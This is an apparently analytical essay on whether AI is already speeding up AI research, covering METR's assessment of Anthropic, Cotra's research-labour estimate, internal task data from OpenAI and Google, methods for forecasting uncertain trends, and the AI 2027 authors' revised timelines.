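METR also tested whether spending more on AI agents to do research keeps producing results. It had an agent look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. People who had worked on the problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking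 the apples that are easiest to reach.

If all automated research were like this, millions of automated researchers would soon run out of easy improvements and then make little progress until a better model arrived. But the agent's results come from a single run on one small model that people had already worked hard to improve. METR could repeat the test with each new generation of AI. If newer agents kept making progress until they had spent millions of dollars instead of thousands, companies could turn extra chips into much more research, and this limit on acceleration would be considerably weaker.

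## Whether AI progress has already sped up

If AI is starting to speed up AI research, progress should already be faster at the companies that use AI most. Outsiders can't easily tell, because these companies keep their strongest models and their research records private. The best evidence so far is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra then argued that a doubling implies a far larger gain in research labour. Data from inside OpenAI and Google are evidence against a speed-up, since their AI systems still fail at many short research tasks.

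### METR's study of Anthropic

The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

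The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that, at that pace, the models gained about as much in one year as in the previous two.

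Some of the models behind this estimate are not on sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Zvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. It thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI has mostly helped human researchers, although some of them described "signs of life" in research that models do on their own.

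METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR read a doubling into ambiguous data because it expected one.

The redactions are a more serious problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers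 go faster. That reason is plausible, but the company under review still decided which evidence the public could see.

The hidden evidence may not be conclusive either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's summary (available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and its staff still disagree with one another.

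Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was vaguer than its data allowed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could have taken that to mean 1.3 as easily as a figure close to two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the real figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

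### The choice of baseline

A speed-up is a ratio, so it depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. If, for example, Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 19, the speed-up is 1.9. But if the old rate was unusually low and 13.5 points would be a fairer figure, the speed-up is only 1.4, even though the new rate is still 19.

METR got a figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Across all the methods METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

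Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is behind can often improve quickly because its rivals have already shown which methods work. It has to slow down once it reaches the front, unless something else speeds it up.

AI progress had also accelerated before the period METR studied. Epoch AI compared four public measures with a straight line starting in 2023 and found strong evidence of faster progress in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. These three measures were best fitted by two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as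 fast as the others.

Companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period. The baseline therefore includes part of an earlier speed-up, which may make the later one look smaller. But the earlier speed-up also shows that a new training method can speed up progress without automated research.

A speed-up of that kind may not last. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and the training process rewards success. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for this can increase the amount tenfold by moving another 9% of the total, but a second tenfold increase would take all of its training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that this growth would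 slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep moving compute to reinforcement learning at that rate.

METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still means almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived. But it shows no sign of the further speedup during 2026 that one might expect if AI research were already accelerating across the whole industry. This comparison is less certain because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

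### Tests that models have nearly mastered

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. On a test with 100 questions, a model that goes from 20 correct answers to 60 has improved a lot. The next model may improve just as much but can gain at most 40 more correct answers. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August estimate partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer measured every gain in ability.

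Time horizons have a similar limit. METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if its suite contains many tasks around that length. If only ten tasks take people longer than a day, a model that solves nine of them could get a much longer horizon than one that solves eight. Making more long tasks is expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

This kind of ceiling usually hides progress, but the choice of tasks can exaggerate it. Most AECI tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on open-ended research. Progress might therefore have sped up by 1.9 times on these tests but by less elsewhere. METR mentions this possibility but also notes, according to uncutnews.ch, that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

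### Cotra's estimate of research labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study and did not see the redacted evidence. She reaches an estimate of about a factor of ten in three steps.

She begins with the two sources of progress, more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the extra progress:

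speed-up in algorithms = 1 + extra progress ÷ algorithms' share of past progress

For total progress to double through faster algorithms alone, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to provide half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they provided two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

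Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and that the pace of discovery is the square root of their product. If compute stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has progressed at double speed for months has used up good ideas faster than usual, so it needs even more labour to maintain that speed. This raises her estimate from between four and nine to roughly ten, which she calls very uncertain.

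The table shows how the result changes if one assumption is wrong. It leaves out the last step and starts from a case in which algorithms used to provide half of all progress.

| Assumption | Labour needed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| AI doubled overall progress | 9 times |
| Algorithms used to provide two thirds of progress | 6 times |
| AI caused only half of the extra progress | 4 times |
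| Overall progress is 1.3 times as fast | 2.6 times |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 25 times |
| Labour counts for two thirds of research input | 5 times |
| Labour counts for one third | 27 times |
| Experiment compute is twice what the old trend would give | 4.5 times |

METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of either 1.3 or 3, and within that range alone the answer varies almost tenfold.

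The step about harder ideas also matters a great deal. Suppose that b, the growth model's parameter for how fast ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. If Anthropic's algorithms are one doubling ahead of the old trend, the company needs twice as much labour to keep up the new pace, and Cotra's four to nine becomes 8 to 18. If ideas have not become noticeably harder to find, it stays at four to nine.

Compute might also limit research more severely than Cotra assumes. If labour and compute replace each other less easily, with ρ at −0.5 in the formula, tripling the pace takes about 42 times as much labour. With ρ at −1, no amount of labour can triple it. Such a tight bottleneck would be a reason to doubt that AI doubled Anthropic's progress. For readers who trust METR's estimate, that estimate is a reason to think the bottleneck is looser.

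### Staff reports and company measures

Cotra cites reports from Anthropic's staff as some support for her estimate. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this is double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

These reports are weak evidence, as METR itself has argued. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that people find such gains hard to estimate. Staff can also estimate the speed-up correctly but overstate its benefit. For example, a researcher might use AI to make a chart in one hour instead of two working days, a sixteenfold speed-up, but she would not have bothered to make it without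 AI. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of their work.

Cotra's tenfold gain is a demanding standard, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days of thinking, talking and typing for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less because they would have to divide the work and coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar definition and calls even a fourfold gain from Anthropic's AI very unlikely. Later models may have reached a fourfold gain, but they would have had to improve very quickly to reach tenfold by October.

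The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers write suggests a lower minimum. They merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must still have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

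Cotra's reasoning also works in reverse. Doubling research labour would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by about a fifth. Quadrupling labour would speed up overall progress by half. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take about nine times as much labour, even without allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. So researchers can find AI extremely useful while their company's models improve only slightly faster.

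Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, where people only supervise. More than 90% involved AI as at least a collaborator, and no area had reached AL5.

If the AL4 work used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, the company gets about 1.35 times as much done. To get ten times as much done, researchers would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. They may be doing some of it much faster, and the share at AL4 has probably grown since August, but the index doesn't show how much time AI saves below that level. The index could also rise because people give AI extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic also acknowledges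 a risk in using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more detailed data than Anthropic on how often AI succeeds at real work inside the company. It released monthly figures for January to July 2026 and extended them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model.

Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for researchers giving AI unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools it uses. Forecasters who convert scores on the capabilities index into time horizons get lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

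Part of this gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, whereas a researcher who knows the project might finish up to ten times as quickly. If we allow for the full factor of ten, gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1 times remain. These equal roughly two doublings, or six to seven months of progress at METR's latest pace. Without that allowance, the gaps equal about a year and a half of progress.

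The trend could be stronger evidence. Naam reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. But a doubling every 3.6 months predicts only slightly more than twofold growth over those four months. As researchers came to trust AI, they might also have given it messier tasks of the same length, which would have hidden some of the improvement. These explanations would be much less convincing if the horizon still lagged after a full year, when the trend predicts tenfold growth.

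AI that fails often can still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher could do a job herself in 60 minutes, and needs five minutes to give AI the instructions and check the result. If AI succeeds half the time and she does the job herself when it fails, she spends 35 minutes on average, so she works 1.7 times as fast. At 80% success she works 3.5 times as fast. But if instructions and checking take 30 minutes, AI that succeeds half the time saves her no time.

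To become ten times as fast with five minutes of checking, she would need AI to succeed about 98% of the time. Letting it retry or running several agents at once would help, but she would have more results to check. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with a moderate speed-up in research but harder to reconcile with Cotra's tenfold gain, unless Anthropic's internal models are much more reliable than the ones OpenAI and Google measured.

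### Spending as the cause

Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that much of the speed-up could have come from Anthropic increasing its spending and other inputs faster. They don't determine how much AI contributed.

Under Cotra's formula, a company that now has twice as many researchers and experiments as it would need to maintain its old pace would improve its algorithms twice as fast, even if AI didn't help its researchers.

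METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which only partly answers this. Staff, data and experiments also cost money, and a company can spend more on them while its largest training runs grow at the old rate. METR did look at headcount and at compute for experiments, but outsiders can't check how it ruled them out as causes. The dispute with Imas and Garicano is therefore mostly about the size of each contribution, which the public version doesn't give.

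The effects of AI and spending are also hard to separate in principle, because much of the extra spending pays for chips that run AI agents. If a company doubles the number of agents and gets more research done, an economist could attribute the gain to more compute or to a larger contribution from AI. Attributing it to AI is more useful for deciding whether research will soon run without people. To predict whether the acceleration can continue, we also need to know how long the company can keep increasing its spending.

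### How the findings could fit together

Most of these results can be true at once. At the invented company whose models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, perhaps two of the nine extra points come from catching up with rivals, two from extra staff and experiments, and five from AI. Progress would then be 1.9 times as fast, as METR found, and AI would account for most of the acceleration, though about 56% rather than 80%. Inputs would explain a good part of it too. By Cotra's reasoning, AI would be doing the work of about four times as many research hours, again before any allowance for harder ideas. AI could provide that much help and still fail at many tasks that take an expert half an hour.

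If METR's 80% is right instead, the same calculation gives about six times as much labour. I can't comfortably reconcile the short horizons at OpenAI and Google with a gain of ten or twelve times.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most useful number would be the compute that a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. One good measure of performance is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. Suppose the compute needed to reach the same perplexity fell to a third of its previous level last year, and to a ninth of last year's level this year. Algorithms then improved twice as fast this year, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row. Perplexity doesn't have the ceiling of a test with 100 questions, and it doesn't depend on which tasks a computer can mark. It misses improvements from later stages of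 training, such as reinforcement learning, so a company would need a second measure for those.

Anthropic could publish this ratio next to the growth in its staff and experiment compute. If algorithms improved much faster while staff and compute stayed on their previous trends, AI would be the most likely cause. If staff and compute had grown enough to account for the change, Imas and Garicano would be right. Publishing the ratio wouldn't reveal how the algorithms work, so McCandlish's worry about helping competitors would apply much less to it than to publishing the methods.

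An experiment would give a clearer answer. A company could pick some research teams at random, let them use only AI models from a year ago, and give them the same compute as the other teams. The difference between what these teams and the others achieved would show how much the newer models add. But few companies in a race would want to slow down their own teams, and researchers who rely on the newest model might refuse to take part.

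The catch-up explanation is easier to test, because catching up has to end. If Anthropic keeps its new pace after it has clearly passed its rivals, its late start can't be the reason for that pace. Comparable internal data from OpenAI and Google would also help, because if AI is the cause, companies that use similar AI systems should all be speeding up.

Discoveries outside the companies are another way to check for acceleration. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for it in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records don't depend on a company's choice of benchmark, but they need to cover a long period because results often come out in batches.

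Better evidence from Anthropic may come from two sources. McCandlish promised a company report on the speed of its progress within weeks of METR's study. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had office space and internal tools at Anthropic since October. They can publish assessments without the company's approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited material, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. The arrangement covers risks, incidents and safety practices, so it would help settle this dispute only if METR could also use it to publish how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving.

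## Assigning probabilities when the rate of progress is uncertain

METR would not be surprised if AI progress at Anthropic were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast as before, and Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence that might narrow this range. A forecaster can still put a probability on a scenario by listing the rates consistent with the data, working out when the scenario would happen at each one, and weighting the results by how likely each rate is. Forecasts of older technologies give some idea of how wide the range of rates should be.

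### How far trend forecasts miss

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and beer. They pretended to be in a past year, fitted an exponential trend to the last five yearly changes in a technology's cost, and extended it by up to 20 years. Then they compared the forecast with the actual costs. They repeated this from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

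They assumed that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. If so, the average squared error of a forecast is:

(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The result is in units of the technology's usual yearly noise, squared. The term τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The term τ²/m comes from not knowing the true rate. If the estimated rate is off by one percentage point a year, the forecast is off by about ten points after ten years, so this part of the squared error grows with the square of the number of years. The fraction in front adjusts for estimating the noise from the same short record.

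| Years of data | Years ahead | From new shocks | From the unknown rate | Typical error, in years' worth of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the unknown rate. For a trend based on two years of AI data, this applies to any forecast more than two years ahead.

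The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because costs that fall unusually fast one year tend to do so the next year too. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. They then gave solar panels about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013, although the price had been falling by about 10% a year. With their rounded figures, the simpler formula gives about 1%.

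AI may be harder to forecast than most of these technologies. The faster a technology improved, the noisier its progress was. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by an average of 57% a year, but a fall of almost nothing or of 80% would have been ordinary in any given year. The AI time horizon has been growing faster than sequencing costs fell. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, but a forecaster can't know in advance which trends will last. Even among the remaining 53, progress was slightly slower than the long-range forecasts predicted.

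A better theory of what drives progress might not improve forecasts much. Many engineers think a product's cost depends on how much of it people have made, a relationship known as Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with extending the cost trend over time. Wright's law did only slightly better, and both methods usually missed in the same direction.

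### Three rates for one trend

In its January update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) gave a different doubling time for each period it looked at. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and we want to know when a model will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings.

| Data used | Doubling time | From 16 to 2,000 hours | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
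|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 20 months | 295 times | 4,700 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 30 months | 48 times | 760 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 45 months | 13 times | 210 hours |

The first and last rows differ by more than two years, only because of how far back the forecaster looks. METR's November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two faster rates. Starting from the 40-hour horizon METR reported that month would bring the date forward by four to eight and a half months, depending on the rate.

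The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or 11 months of progress at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

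Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a small and biased sample. How much this matters for forecasting depends on whether the bias changes with the length of the task. If METR's testers take twice as long as typical experts on every task, all measured horizons are double their true length, and the forecast date for reaching any given horizon moves later by one doubling time. But if their times are right for one-hour tasks and four times too long for tasks measured at 40 hours, a measured rise from 1 to 40 hours was really a rise from 1 to 10 hours, and the true doubling time is about 60% longer than the measured one.

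### Mean, median and the chance of crossing a line

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives each of the three rates a one-in-three chance. The rates are estimated from much of the same data, so they aren't independent.

The average of the three growth factors is about 118. If she instead calculates growth from the average rate, in doublings per year, she gets only 57, and if she uses the average doubling time, she gets 38. The results differ because raising the rate adds far more growth than lowering it by the same amount removes. When the rate is uncertain, a forecaster who uses a single average rate will underestimate average growth.

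That doesn't make 118 the best forecast. Starting from 16 hours, it gives a mean horizon of about 1,900 hours after two years, but the horizon is below 800 hours in two of the three cases and 4,700 in the third. The median is 760 hours. The chance of passing 2,000 hours is one in three, which she couldn't have worked out from the mean or the median.

The mean also depends heavily on the fastest case. If the fastest doubling time were 60 days instead of 89, average growth would be about 1,550-fold, 13 times as high, but the median and the chance of passing 2,000 hours would stay the same. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs for a similar reason. In their model, uncertainty about the rate makes the mean cost eventually grow without limit as the forecast extends further into the future, even for a technology that is probably getting cheaper.

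The right number depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a safeguard will be ready before AI can do a year of work needs the probability that AI will reach that level first, while an investor whose profit is proportional to growth needs the mean of the possible growth outcomes.

### When the trend itself changes

All three rows assume a constant doubling time. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in trend among the technologies they studied, but not enough to make forecasting useless. An additional reason AI's trend could break is that AI systems may increasingly do the research that produces it. Progress could also slow down if companies can no longer increase spending or computing power as quickly.

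A forecaster can give these breaks their own probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that automated research takes the horizon past 2,000 hours within two years, a 10% chance that progress stalls well below that, and a 70% chance that one of the three constant rates continues. The chance of passing 2,000 hours is then 20% plus a third of 70%, or 43%. If she instead gives automated research 10% and a stall 20%, it falls to 33%. She can't choose between these pairs using data on past doubling times. She needs evidence about whether AI is already speeding up research, and most of that evidence is inside the companies.

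### Updating on evidence that outsiders can't check

With Bayes' rule, we can use such evidence by comparing how often we would see it if a claim were true with how often we would see it if the claim were false.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's report to mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR estimated a total speed-up of 1.9 times and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, and 80% of 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the Lifland team's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

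If the starting probability is 4%, AI has caused a speed-up of at least 1.7 times in 40 of 1,000 possible worlds. Suppose METR would report this speed-up in 60% of those 40 worlds and mistakenly report it in 3% of the other 960. That gives 24 correct reports and about 29 mistaken ones, so after reading such a report, we should think there is a 45% chance that the speed-up is real.

This treats the redacted evidence as if we had seen it. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that that evidence is worthless, and that if it is, METR would report a large speed-up one time in five whether or not the speed-up was real.

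| | Correct reports | Mistaken reports | Chance that the speed-up is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence taken at face value | 24 | 29 | 45% |
| One-in-four chance that it is worthless | 20 | 70 | 22% |

The discount halves the probability, because even a small chance that the evidence is worthless greatly increases the number of mistaken reports. But 22% is still more than five times the starting figure, so doubts about the evidence are a reason to revise the earlier estimate less, rather than to ignore the report.

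The earlier estimate may also have been out of date. Zvi notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before the report, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. Someone who had raised her estimate to 15% by then would reach 78% if she took the evidence at face value and 55% if she applied the discount. But she would have to be careful not to count the same evidence twice, because the documentation and METR's report both draw on Anthropic's own data.

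Each of METR's claims should get a different discount. Its finding that test scores rose faster rests partly on published scores. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR is even less sure about the next twelve months. It saw no major obstacle to further progress but has no confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 depend most on this claim, which has the weakest support.

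Critics also question whether METR can check Anthropic while relying on the company for access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who thinks the acceleration is dramatic, agrees with the sceptics that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

### AI 2027 and its forecasting model

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and have repeatedly graded and revised it since, which makes it a good test of how forecasters handle an uncertain rate of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario's claims. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, which causes an intelligence explosion. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early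 2028, while the American government strengthens its ties to the AI companies.

One author has said that these dates were earlier than the team's medians, though close to what most of them considered the most likely date. The median and the most likely date can easily differ. If someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to each of the next two years and spreads the other 50% over the decades after that, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance the event comes later. Many readers took the scenario as a prediction that the event would happen in 2027.

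The forecast's main weakness was that it used METR's time horizon to predict when AI could take over all programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the one before.

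These two uncertainties affect each other. Suppose the horizon is now one work week and the next doubling takes four months.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One work year | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1,000 work years | 62 months | 32 months |
| Infinite | never | 40 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, progress meets any requirement within 40 months, even an infinite one. The predicted date then depends mainly on the assumption that doublings speed up, and a few years of noisy data can't show whether that assumption is right.

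The authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming. Largely for this reason, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original model in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI forecasts, had already celebrated the change in the authors' views in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He called the original a work of fiction and argued that the United States had built its national policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. Less than a year later, METR reported the kind of early speed-up that the authors had come to expect less of.

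### How the scenario did in 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that progress overall was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July after more data came in, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

They used the 65% to recalculate the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence took all of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, without that adjustment, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

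A single number for the pace of progress hides large differences between predictions. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

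The most important prediction in *AI 2027*, how much AI would speed up software research, did badly. According to Second Thoughts, the scenario's authors estimated that the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A co-author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's revenue prediction. Revenue measures whether customers find AI useful, but the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on faster research. If the research speed-up were far behind, the scenario could fail even with every other prediction on schedule.

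The grade also depended on which version of the forecast was used. The time horizon at 80% success was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, so by that measure the forecast was accurate. But the published graph contained an error, and the time horizon was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, about a third slower than predicted.

### Revisions in both directions

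The authors moved their dates later in 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. The table shows their median dates for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

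Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had cut their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered from three years to one his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need. At four months per doubling, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

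By August they preferred a method that doesn't use the time horizon. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of two, so AI added 100% to their speed. He assumed that this added speed doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would make programming 20 times as fast. The added speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result is May 2028. Changing one assumption at a time gives other dates:

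| Changed assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Added speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs a 32-fold speed-up | September 2028 |
| AI now makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast | May 2029 |

The authors had reasons to consider all of these values. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and the authors' full model used a 32-fold speed-up in its median case. A METR study had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low. Even so, the method needs less guesswork than extending the time horizon, because a speed-up of 20 or 32 is easier to connect with full automation than a horizon of one or three years.

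The medians alone make these forecasts look more precise than they were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, with a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident it would arrive were therefore about 40 years apart, although their medians differed by about two years.

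### Whether the November revision went too far

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the team announced that an intelligence explosion in 2027 now looked likely. All its members expect a superhuman AI researcher that year, meaning a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts Lifland's earlier median for this at about 2030. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), will arrive before 2028.

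They reached similar dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

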